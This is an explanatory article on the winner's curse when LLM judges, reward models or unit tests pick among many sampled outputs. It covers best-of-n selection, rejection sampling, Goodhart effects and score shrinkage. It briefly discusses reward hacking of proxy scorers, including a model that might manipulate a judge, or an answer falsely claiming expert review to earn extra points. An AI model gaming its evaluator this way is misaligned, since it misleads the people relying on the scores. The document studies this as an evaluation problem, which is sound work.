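# The Winner's Curse When AI Judges Pick the Best of Many Sampled Outputs

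## Best-of-n selection, AI judges and the winner's curse

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, some better than others. A best-of-n system runs the prompt n times, has a second program score each answer, and returns the answer with the highest score. The scorer is very often itself a language model, called an LLM judge. Judges make mistakes, and an answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the judge overrated it, so picking the highest score tends to favor overrated answers. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, in which something chosen for its high estimate tends to be worth less than the estimate.

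### What a judge does, and how people check it

An LLM judge reads a prompt and an answer, usually with instructions about what a good answer looks like, and gives a verdict. Some judges return a score, say from 1 to 10, while others only accept or reject. The verdict stands in for a reference label that is harder to get, such as a human rater's opinion, the result of a hidden test for code, or the known answer to a maths problem. An answer's quality is its true value on that reference standard, regardless of the judge's verdict.

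Developers test a judge by collecting some outputs, getting reference labels for them, and running the judge on the same outputs. The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. If the judge and the human raters give the same verdict on 180 answers out of 200, the agreement rate is 90%. For a judge that gives scores, the developers first have to set a pass mark, such as counting 7 or above as an accept. The source of the 200 answers matters a lot. They are usually ordinary outputs, taken as the model produced them, so the 90% measures agreement on ordinary outputs.

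Best-of-n then uses the same judge to select an output. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe it as a short algorithm that draws n outputs independently from one model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Their scores come from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response and serves the same purpose here as an LLM judge. They call its score the "proxy reward" and the quality it is supposed to track the "true reward". Best-of-n is popular because it is simple and because, as they note, it often matches methods that retrain the model and use more resources.

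Rejection sampling is the version of best-of-n selection for judges that only accept or reject. The system draws outputs until the judge accepts one or until it has tried n. In both procedures, the user sees only the winning output.

### Ten answers, one of them overrated

Suppose a model writes ten answers to one prompt. Nine are correct, and the judge gives each of them 8 out of 10. The tenth is wrong but fluent, and the judge gives it 9. With a pass mark of 7, the judge accepts all ten and is right about nine of them, so its agreement rate on these answers is 90%.

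Best-of-10 gives the user the wrong answer every time, while picking one of the ten at random would do so only 10% of the time. The judge's agreement rate on winners is therefore zero, even though the judge and the answers are the same in both cases.

The problem gets worse as the system scores more answers. If it scores two of the ten, picked at random, the wrong one is among them 20% of the time; if it scores five, 50% of the time. In practice, the system would draw fresh answers for each request. If one output in ten is wrong but overrated in this way, the probability that ten fresh draws include at least one such output is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The agreement rate would then be about 35% on winners, compared with 90% on random outputs.

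Rejection sampling does better on this example because its yes/no verdict ignores the one-point difference that put the wrong answer ahead. All ten answers pass, so the system returns whichever it draws first, and the wrong answer comes up one time in ten, as it would with no judge.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives a similar example. If a large heap holds one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing from only the bad ones.

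This example uses scores chosen to make best-of-10 do badly. If the judge had given the wrong answer 7.5 instead of 9, its agreement rate would still be 90%, but best-of-10 would never return the wrong answer. The result depends on where the judge's mistakes fall in its ranking, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

### Oil leases

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), published a paper on bidding for oil and gas leases. The economist Richard Thaler (1988) credits them with the first discussion of the concept, and the trade magazine article *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* (AAPG Explorer) credits them with the phrase as well. According to the article, Arco had won everything it bid on in one sale, which left it short of money for a couple of years, and the engineers'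 job was to keep that from happening again.

The engineers reasoned that when several companies bid for the same tract, none of them knows how much oil is under it, so each makes an estimate. The company with the highest estimate will tend to bid the most and win. So even if the companies' estimates are right on average, their estimates for the tracts they win will tend to be too high. A later paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, tested this hypothesis in a formal model and found that it holds much more generally than the engineers had claimed.

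Thaler describes a classroom version of the winner's curse. A teacher fills a jar with coins and auctions it to the class. Very probably, the average bid will be well under the value of the coins and the winner will still overpay.

The engineers claimed that companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore oil leases. Economists have often argued hotly over whether the winner's curse exists, according to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a review of the auction research. The effect is disputed partly because companies that know about it can bid less to compensate. An AI judge that scores ten answers one at a time makes no such adjustment unless someone builds one in.

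Another difference is that in an auction many bidders estimate the value of one object and the most optimistic bidder wins, whereas in best-of-n one judge estimates the value of many objects and the procedure selects the one the judge rates highest. This makes best-of-n closer to an ordinary decision between options.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. An unbiased estimate can contain errors, but for any given option it equals the true value on average. Picking the highest estimate introduces a bias, so the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate.

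The proof takes a few lines, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Write V for an option's estimate and μ for its true value. Let "pick" be the option with the highest estimate and "best" the option with the highest true value. Then

V(pick) − μ(pick) ≥ V(pick) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best).

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the pick. The last quantity averages zero because the estimate for the best option is unbiased, so the first quantity, the disappointment, averages zero or more. The argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or independent errors.

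In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment. It rises to 1.54 with ten options and keeps growing, more and more slowly, as options are added. If an LLM judge has a random error of about one point on a ten-point scale, the winner among ten equally good answers will look about a point and a half better than it is, on average. The user loses nothing by choosing that answer, since the others are no better, but would be misled by trusting its score.

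The error is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with different true values, −Δ, 0 and +Δ. Their original figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When the spacing Δ is one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The expected disappointment falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two standard deviations and 0.07 at three. So the curse fades as the options differ more, but much more slowly than the 2006 paper indicated. Several answers from one model to the same prompt may well be close in quality, in which case most of the curse remains.

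Shared errors reduce this bias. For example, two options might have equal value, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is too high on average. If the errors always go the same way, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, and the bias disappears. A judge that is too generous to every answer on a certain topic makes this kind of shared error, which inflates the scores but doesn't affect which answer wins.

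Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which treats each estimate as noisy and moves it towards what one would have expected beforehand. The idea has spread unevenly. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote an article with much the same analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, reports that only three papers have cited that article in about twenty years. Bastani et al. (2026), in *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, surveyed recent papers in *Management Science*, which had published Smith and Winkler's paper, and examined the common practice of evaluating a decision with a model. They argue that the estimation errors go uncorrected and often produce large predicted improvements where none exist. Reporting the judge's average score for best-of-n winners as a measure of their quality is much the same practice.

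### Choosing a prompt on a small benchmark

Some recent papers use "winner's curse" and even "best-of-N" for a different problem with language models. A developer tests many prompts on a small set of questions, keeps the most accurate one and reports its accuracy. The reported number is too high because the winning prompt's score is partly due to luck in which questions were used. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, measures this on three text-classification tasks with two small models. The excess grows with the number of prompts and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions. With 100 prompts and 100 questions, it reached 8.8 percentage points on one task. Smith and Winkler's point about shared errors applies here too. A pool of more than 100 prompts behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, and a correction that treated all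 the prompts as independent was worse than no correction.

Selecting with a benchmark and selecting with an AI judge are statistically related, but their errors have different sources. In benchmark selection the answer key is right about every question, and the error comes from having too few questions, so more questions or fresh ones fix it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol along these lines, which chooses the winner on one part of the data, evaluates it on another and repeats this over many splits. Fresh prompts don't help when the judge itself errs, because a judge that overrated one fluent wrong answer will probably overrate a similar one. Only a reference label from outside the judge will expose the error. The error also recurs on every request, since best-of-n makes a new choice each time, while a developer using a benchmark chooses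 once.

A project can easily have both problems. If a team tries thirty wordings of the judge's instructions and keeps the one that agrees best with a small set of human labels, that agreement rate is somewhat inflated before the judge has selected any outputs.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The curse is also a case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for high noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure to extreme values, where it no longer relates to the goal as it did in the ordinary range. In causal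 Goodhart, someone intervenes to raise the measure and the intervention breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without students learning more. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals knows about the measure and exploits it.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart are the two kinds that matter for best-of-n. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, someone sets a threshold on the measure and keeps whatever scores above it, as an accept/reject judge does. They point out that this kind of selection is enough to cause both effects. The causal effect needs an intervention and the adversarial effect needs a second agent, whereas best-of-n only chooses among samples from a fixed generator.

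In the simple regressional model, high-scoring items are worse than their scores suggest but still better on average than the rest, so picking the top one remains sensible. In the extremal case, the top item can be worse than a random one. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the relation between measure and goal changes once the measure passes a certain point. The ten answers above fit that pattern, since a score of 8 reliably indicates a correct answer but a 9 indicates a wrong one. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this kind of failure may be invisible under weak optimization. A developer who tests best-of-2, finds that it helps, and then deploys best-of-64 could miss it.

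Setting the other two aside is a simplification, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of optimizing against reward models, makes much the same one. It uses "causal" more loosely, for a judge that has learned to reward long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selection then produces longer answers that are no better, which the paper says should look just like the regressional effect in its data. It leaves out the adversarial effect because the models of 2022 were judged not capable enough to manipulate a scorer, and warns that its results might stop holding once models are.

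Demski and Garrabrant give a reason for caution that applies whatever the generator's goals. A large and varied enough space of options is bound to contain some that act as adversaries. Among thousands of sampled answers, one might claim that an expert has already checked the result. If the judge gives extra points for that claim, best-of-n will select the answer, even if the generator produced the claim by chance.

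## Judges that accept or reject: resampling until something passes

In the ten-answer example, rejection sampling was unharmed only because the judge accepted every answer. A useful judge rejects most wrong outputs, but it still accepts some, and it also rejects some correct ones. The outcome on a given prompt depends on three numbers. The solve rate p is the chance that one draw from the generator is correct. The true-accept rate t is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-accept rate f is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.

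### The success formula

The probability that a draw is correct and accepted is a = tp, and the probability that it is wrong and accepted is f(1 − p). The judge therefore accepts a draw with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If it rejects the draw, the system draws again.

To return a correct output on the third try, for example, the system needs two rejections and then a correct output that the judge accepts, which has probability (1 − s)² × a. Adding up the same kind of term for every try from the first to the nth gives a geometric series, and its sum is

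P(correct output within n tries) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second bracket is the chance that the judge accepts something within n tries, which approaches 1 as n grows. The fraction a/s is the precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and it doesn't depend on n. More tries make the system more likely to return something, but they don't make that output more likely to be correct. So a/s is a ceiling on success for that prompt, whatever the number of tries.

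Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version that covers samples from several generators. The system draws all n outputs, then picks one of the accepted ones at random, ignoring any scores. The proof assigns every output an imaginary arrival time, chosen at random between 0 and 1. Because these times put the outputs in a random order, picking a random accepted output is the same as picking the accepted output that arrived first. A system therefore loses nothing by stopping at the first acceptance. When Iyengar simulated both procedures on the competitive programming problems in CodeContests, early stopping reached about the same success rate and spent 5–25% less.

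The formula assumes the draws are independent, which is true when the system sends the same prompt in a fresh context each time. The formula doesn't apply if the system shows the model its failed attempts before each retry.

### A judge that agrees 90% of the time

Suppose t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and p = 0.2. The judge gives the right verdict on 90% of correct outputs and on 90% of wrong ones, so its agreement rate on random outputs is 90%.

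Out of 100 draws, 20 are correct and the judge accepts 18 of them. The other 80 are wrong and the judge accepts 8. So 18 of the 26 accepted outputs are correct, a precision of 69%. Since the system returns only accepted outputs, the judge is right about a returned output exactly when that output is correct. Its agreement rate on returned outputs is therefore also 69%, compared with 90% on random outputs. The rate is lower because wrong outputs are four times as common as correct ones, so accepting just 10% of them adds 8 wrong outputs to the 18 correct ones.

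An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, which is 9 here. The odds start at 1 to 4 and end at 9 to 4, which is a precision of 69%. If the generator solved the prompt half the time, the odds would end at 9 to 1 and the precision would be 90%, equal to the agreement rate. At a solve rate of 80% the precision is 97%, so on easy prompts the agreement rate understates the precision. At a solve rate of 2% the precision is only 16%. The agreement rate is 90% in every case because this judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs.

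Resampling still helps a great deal in this example. With one try, the system returns a correct output 18% of the time, slightly below the 20% without a judge, because the judge sometimes rejects a correct output and there are no further draws to replace it. The rate rises to 48% with four tries and 69% with sixteen. In nearly all of the other 31% of cases, the system returns a wrong output.

Real LLM judges can be much weaker than this. Iyengar used public data on eight LLM judges that had checked answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Acceptance by such a judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.8, so on a prompt with a 20% solve rate, 31% of accepted answers would be correct. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers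 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, which limits how much a majority vote could help.

### When some prompts are harder than others

So far every prompt has had the same solve rate. Now suppose that the generator solves half the prompts 40% of the time and never solves the other half. The average solve rate is still 20%, and the same judge still has a 90% agreement rate on random outputs. Precision is still 69% with one try, but it falls with more tries.

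| Tries allowed | Equal prompts: correct returned | Equal prompts: wrong returned | Equal prompts: precision | Mixed prompts: correct returned | Mixed prompts: wrong returned | Mixed prompts: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 69% | 18% | 8% | 69% |
| 4 | 48% | 22% | 69% | 38% | 24% | 62% |
| 8 | 63% | 28% | 69% | 42% | 36% | 54% |
| 16 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 43% | 48% | 47% |
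| No limit | 69% | 31% | 69% | 43% | 57% | 43% |

The varying difficulty of the prompts must cause this fall, because the judge's error rates are the same on every prompt and every try. On a solvable prompt, the judge accepts 42% of draws and most of these are correct, so the system usually stops early with a correct output. On an impossible prompt, every draw is wrong, but the judge still accepts one in ten. The system keeps drawing until the judge makes a mistake, which happens within sixteen tries on 81% of the impossible prompts.

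Later tries therefore go mostly to prompts for which no correct output is available. These make up 85% of the prompts that remain after four rejections. Outputs that the judge accepts on the first try are correct 69% of the time, compared with 36% on the fifth try and only about 10% on the ninth. Logging how many tries each answer took provides a warning sign that the judge's verdict alone doesn't.

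In the table, going from eight tries to sixteen raises the share of correct outputs by about half a percentage point and the share of wrong ones by twelve points. A team that tracks only the share of prompts answered correctly would see almost no change and might conclude that the extra tries were harmless.

Splitting prompts into solvable and impossible ones oversimplifies only slightly. On a set of 128 competition maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Using the measured solve rate of each problem, Iyengar calculates that the true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

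Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found the same problem while studying how to divide a budget of tries among many prompts. Bae's method used a related model's past results to send more tries to the prompts that looked solvable. With a perfect verifier and an average of 16 tries per prompt, it raised the share of problems solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. When Bae added errors to the verifier, the gain shrank by about 40% at a 2% false-accept rate and almost disappeared at 5%, because most of the hopeless prompts had already left the pool with a wrong answer. Over 16 tries, a 5% false-accept rate gives a 56% chance of at least one false accept. The average solve rates were between 1% and 9%, so a 5% false-accept rate equaled or exceeded the solve rate on much of the data. Bae concludes that the false-accept rate has to be well below the solve rate for the method to work.

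### Unit tests that miss bugs

The ceiling was first studied in detail on computer code, with unit tests as the judge. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks that each come with a few tests. Other researchers had extended both collections with many more tests per task, so Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to accept or reject programs and the extended tests as the reference label. Their models, which ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

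For example, one task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B, an older open model, returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

For each model, Stroebl and colleagues estimated the share of passing programs that were correct, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited tries. Weaker models had a lower ceiling, and the ceiling rose almost linearly with single-try accuracy on both benchmarks. If a weak model's ceiling is below a strong model's single-try accuracy, the weak model can't match one attempt by the strong model, however many times it is sampled. Many of the weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

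The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, and the relation was stronger on these tasks than overall. The reference labels also contained errors. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mostly because of a bug in the extended tests. Keeping those tasks would have inflated the number of false accepts.

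These experiments are two years old, but recent ones still find a gap. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that lets a small model retry until its answer passes a set of public tests. The answers are then graded on final tests that the system never sees during the retries. With one model, 25 of the 69 accepted candidates failed the final tests, and with another, 11 of 62 did. The public tests rejected no candidate that would have passed the final tests. For the second model, the two sets of tests agreed on 91% of all recorded candidates, and the public tests had a precision of 82%.

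### How many tries to allow

In the success formula, extra tries never reduce the chance of a correct output, but they can still do harm if a wrong output is worse than none. To measure this harm, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program 1 point, deducted between 0 and 8 points for a wrong program that passed the tests, and gave 0 points when no program passed. They then computed the average score for every limit up to 200 tries, shuffling the order of the samples 1,000 times.

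When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. The share of returned programs that were wrong also rose with the number of tries, even though each draw is independent of the others. Their explanation is the same as in the mixed-prompt example. The models solved most tasks either nearly always or almost never, so the long searches were mostly on the hard tasks.

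If a wrong output does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, another try is worth making only if an output accepted on that try would be correct with probability above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when the harm and the good are equal and 80% when the harm is four times as large. When all prompts are equally hard, the probability is the same on every try, so the system should either not sample at all or keep resampling until an output passes. When difficulty varies, the probability falls from one try to the next, and the system should stop once it drops below the threshold, which it eventually does.

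Stroebl and colleagues also built a two-type model of this, using rates they had measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these numbers, a program that passes on the first try is correct 84% of the time, on the second try 58%, and on the third 42%. The system should therefore stop after two tries if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one try if a wrong program does twice as much harm.

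Precision falls faster for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not identify why. As tries were added, the share of wrong programs among those returned rose steeply with Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly with the Code Llama models, an older family from Meta. The best limit on tries was also much higher for the Code Llama models, especially when the penalty for returning a wrong program was small. A limit tuned on one generator may therefore be a poor fit for another.

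### Stronger generators write more convincing wrong answers

Iyengar repeated part of this work in October 2026 and got a result that seems to point the other way. On the HumanEval tasks, wrong programs by stronger models passed the original tests more often than wrong programs by weaker models. The false-accept rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between single-try accuracy and the false-accept rate was 0.97 (1 would mean identical orderings). It was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, and the three models tested on CodeContests came out in the same order.

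Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models are more prone to false positives, while Iyengar found that stronger models have the higher false-positive rate. Both are right, because they measure different things under nearly the same name. Iyengar measures the false-accept rate f, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. The ceiling in Stroebl and colleagues' charts is the precision, which is the share of passing programs that are correct.

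An example with invented solve rates shows how f and precision can rise together. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Out of 1,000 programs, the 100 correct ones pass along with about 14 of the 900 wrong ones, so 88% of the passing programs are correct. Suppose the strong model solves 85% of tasks and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then the 850 correct programs pass along with about 47 of the 150 wrong ones, so 95% of the passing programs are correct. Precision rises whenever the odds of drawing a correct program grow by a larger factor than f does. Here the odds grow about fifty-fold and f grows about twenty-fold.

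This only has to hold on average, and it can fail on a particular task. On a task that both models nearly always get wrong, the strong model has no advantage in solve rate, and its false-accept rate is higher, so resampling accepts a wrong answer sooner.

The pattern probably arises because weak models often write programs that fail on ordinary inputs, which any test will catch, while a strong model's mistakes tend to be in rare cases that a short list of tests leaves out. An LLM judge could similarly miss one bad step in a fluent argument. Iyengar found a similar pattern with reward models. When the cutoff score for accepting an answer was fixed, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. After Iyengar reset the cutoff for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did,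 which is what chance would give. The reward models were scoring all of the larger model's answers higher, right or wrong. Unit tests and judges that only answer yes or no have no cutoff to adjust.

A false-accept rate measured on one generator's outputs may be badly wrong for the next generator's. Iyengar advises measuring the verifier again whenever the generator changes. The error would be easy to miss, because a team that upgrades its generator will usually see precision improve even as the judge gets worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

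### False accepts cost more than false rejects

A false accept ends the search with a wrong output, while a false reject only leads to another try. In Bae's experiment, a 5% false-accept rate eliminated the gain, but wrongly rejecting 20% of the correct answers barely changed it. The odds form of precision explains why. Rejecting a fifth of the correct outputs cuts t/f, the ratio of the true-accept rate to the false-accept rate, by 20%, while raising the false-accept rate from 1% to 5% cuts it by 80%.

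Rejecting outputs only works if there are attempts left to replace them. Iyengar studied a coding agent that fixes reported bugs in real software, with an LLM judging each proposed fix. With one attempt per bug, keeping only fixes that the judge gave a probability above 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's method for choosing these settings used no judge for one attempt, a lenient cutoff for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

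Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used a much stricter test. Their system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra models, wrote proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. It generated up to 384 proofs per problem in its first round and revised the best of them in later rounds, so it did more than resample. It stopped searching at the end of the current round once two of the models had judged the same proof eight times each and accepted it as complete and correct all 16 times.

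Moshkov and colleagues audited this rule on 300 proofs from a set of practice problems, using a jury of three AI models from other companies to provide the reference labels. The rule accepted 1.1% of the proofs that the jury considered wrong and rejected 81.3% of those it considered correct. Of the 25 proofs the rule accepted, 23 were correct by the jury's standard, a precision of 92%. A looser rule requiring only 12 of the 16 verdicts rejected 30.9% of the correct proofs but accepted 25.4% of the wrong ones. These rates imply that about 65% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

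The looser rule gave the same verdict as the jury on about 72% of the 300 proofs, and the strict rule on about 66%. A developer who chose between them by agreement rate would pick the looser rule and stop far more searches on a wrong proof. Moshkov and colleagues chose the 300 proofs to include many difficult, high-scoring ones, so these percentages can be used to compare the two rules but not to estimate how often either would err in general.

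The strict rule accepted two flawed proofs. The jury gave one 6 points out of 7 because of a small formal slip, and the other 0 because it depended on an invalid step and its answer had an explicit counterexample. All three Nemotron models had given both proofs full marks eight times out of eight, so no stricter version of the rule would have rejected them.

The jury may have scored proofs slightly too high. For the proofs found by the competition deadline, the Nemotron judges and the jury each gave a total of roughly 32 points, two more than the official human graders. The whole excess came from two problems that the official graders scored 1 out of 7, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. The Nemotron panel hadn't accepted either proof, so these weren't false accepts, but the same kind of error on the practice problems would make the 92% a little too high.

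## Judges that give scores: how the winner's error grows with n

A judge that gives scores ranks the outputs, while an accept/reject judge treats all the outputs it accepts alike. Each extra sample can raise the top score, and a higher top score tends to come with both higher quality and a larger scoring error. A simple statistical model gives the expected size of each.

### Score equals quality plus error

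For a given prompt, let S = Q + E, where S is the judge's score for an answer, Q is the answer's quality and E is the judge's error, which is positive when the judge overrates the answer. Q is measured relative to the generator's average on that prompt, so an average answer has Q = 0. This model assumes that, across sampled answers, Q and E are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. It also assumes that they are independent, so the judge is equally likely to overrate good and bad answers.

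Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variance σ_s² = σ_q² + σ_e². If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The top score depends on a number usually written m_n, the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As Ben-Haim shows, the chance that all n draws fall below some value x is the chance that one draw does, raised to the power n. This gives the distribution of the highest draw, and m_n is its average. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), a blog post, gives the integral for m_n, which a computer can evaluate quickly. There is no simple exact formula for general n, and the usual approximation, the square root of 2 ln n, grows at the right rate for large n but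 is much too high for small n. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that for n = 4 it gives 1.67, while the true value is 1.03.

The winner's score averages σ_s × m_n above the generator's average. To split that score into quality and error, note that best-of-n uses nothing except the scores, so a winner with a score of 3 is on average exactly as good as any other output with a score of 3. If quality and error have the same spread, an output that scores 3 is as likely to have quality 1 and error 2 as quality 2 and error 1, so on average each accounts for half of the score. When the spreads differ, each accounts for a share equal to its share of the variance. Multiplying those shares by the winner's average score gives

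winner's expected quality = m_n × σ_q² / σ_s

winner's expected error = m_n × σ_e² / σ_s.

The table gives the results when quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1.

| n | m_n | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Winner's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
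| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the winner's apparent advantage is error at every n. The overstatement grows from 0.40 with two samples to 2.29 with a thousand, but quality grows by the same amount, so in this model more samples always give a better answer. The gain per sample shrinks, though. The first 16 samples raise quality by 1.25, and the next 984 raise it by 1.04.

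The pattern is the same with a noisier judge, but error makes up more of the apparent gain. If the errors vary half as widely as quality does, error makes up 20% of the gain. If they vary twice as widely, it makes up 80%, and a best-of-16 winner looks 3.95 better than average when it is really 0.79 better. If all the answers are equally good, the case Smith and Winkler started from, the whole gain is error.

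A perfect judge would return answers with average quality σ_q × m_n. The imperfect judge achieves a fraction σ_q/σ_s of that, which is also the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt. When quality and judge error have equal spreads, the fraction is 0.71, so best-of-16 gets 71% of the improvement that perfect selection would give. The fraction doesn't depend on n.

As n grows, the judge becomes less likely to pick the single best answer. Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* show that when scores and true quality have a correlation of about 0.7, the top-scored of six items is the best one about half the time. To do as well with 16 items, the correlation has to be about 0.83, and with 100 items about 0.91. For any imperfect judge, the chance falls towards 1/n as n grows, which is the chance for a random pick. Even when the judge misses the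 best answer, the one it picks can still be far above average.

Scores also correlate less with quality among the top-scoring outputs. When quality and judge error have equal spreads, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs, but only about 0.36 within the top-scoring sixteenth and 0.30 within the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that under normal, independent errors this correlation goes to zero as the cutoff rises, but extremely slowly. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), calls this outcome "benign" because quality keeps rising even as the measure becomes worse at ranking the best candidates.

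### Shrinking the winner's score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, uses the same quality-plus-noise model for regressional Goodhart. Their formula for the expected quality of an output with score s, in the notation used here, is

expected quality = μ + (s − μ) × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²),

where μ is the generator's average quality on the prompt and the judge's errors average zero. If the judge is generous on average, its average generosity has to come off the score first.

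The fraction at the end, the shrinkage factor, is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. It pulls the score back towards the average. Suppose that answers to a prompt have an average quality of 6, and that quality and error both have a standard deviation of one point. The shrinkage factor is then one half, and a winner with a score of 9 has a quality of 7.5 on average. Animal breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

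The formula is exact when both quality and error are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also prove that it holds approximately for small errors with any distribution, as long as quality is normal. In either case, expected quality rises steadily with the score. They point out that true reward eventually fell in their experiments as measured reward rose, which could not happen if this were the only Goodhart effect.

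Shrinkage corrects the score that a developer reports for the winner, but it usually doesn't change which answer wins. When every answer gets the same factor and the same average, the corrected scores keep the original order. The order can change when the judge is more reliable on some answers than on others. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that an option with a lower but more accurate estimate may be the better choice. For example, suppose a judge gives a long technical answer a 9 and a short one an 8, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points on long answers and 0.5 on short ones. With the same average of 6 and the same spread of quality as before, the long answer shrinks to 6.6 and the short one to 7.6, so the short answer wins.

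To find the shrinkage factor, a developer can get reference labels for several answers to each of many prompts, subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the labels, and fit a line that predicts label from score. The slope is the factor.

Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction on a related problem, in which language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better than the current version on a small set of questions. In each round the model wrote four candidates, which Hu and Tang also scored on a large separate set to measure how good they really were. When the selection used 16 questions, the best-scoring candidate's true advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The measured advantage was 5.0 percentage points too high on average. After Hu and Tang shrank it by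 a factor calculated only from data the rewriting loop already had, the average was within 0.6 points of the true advantage.

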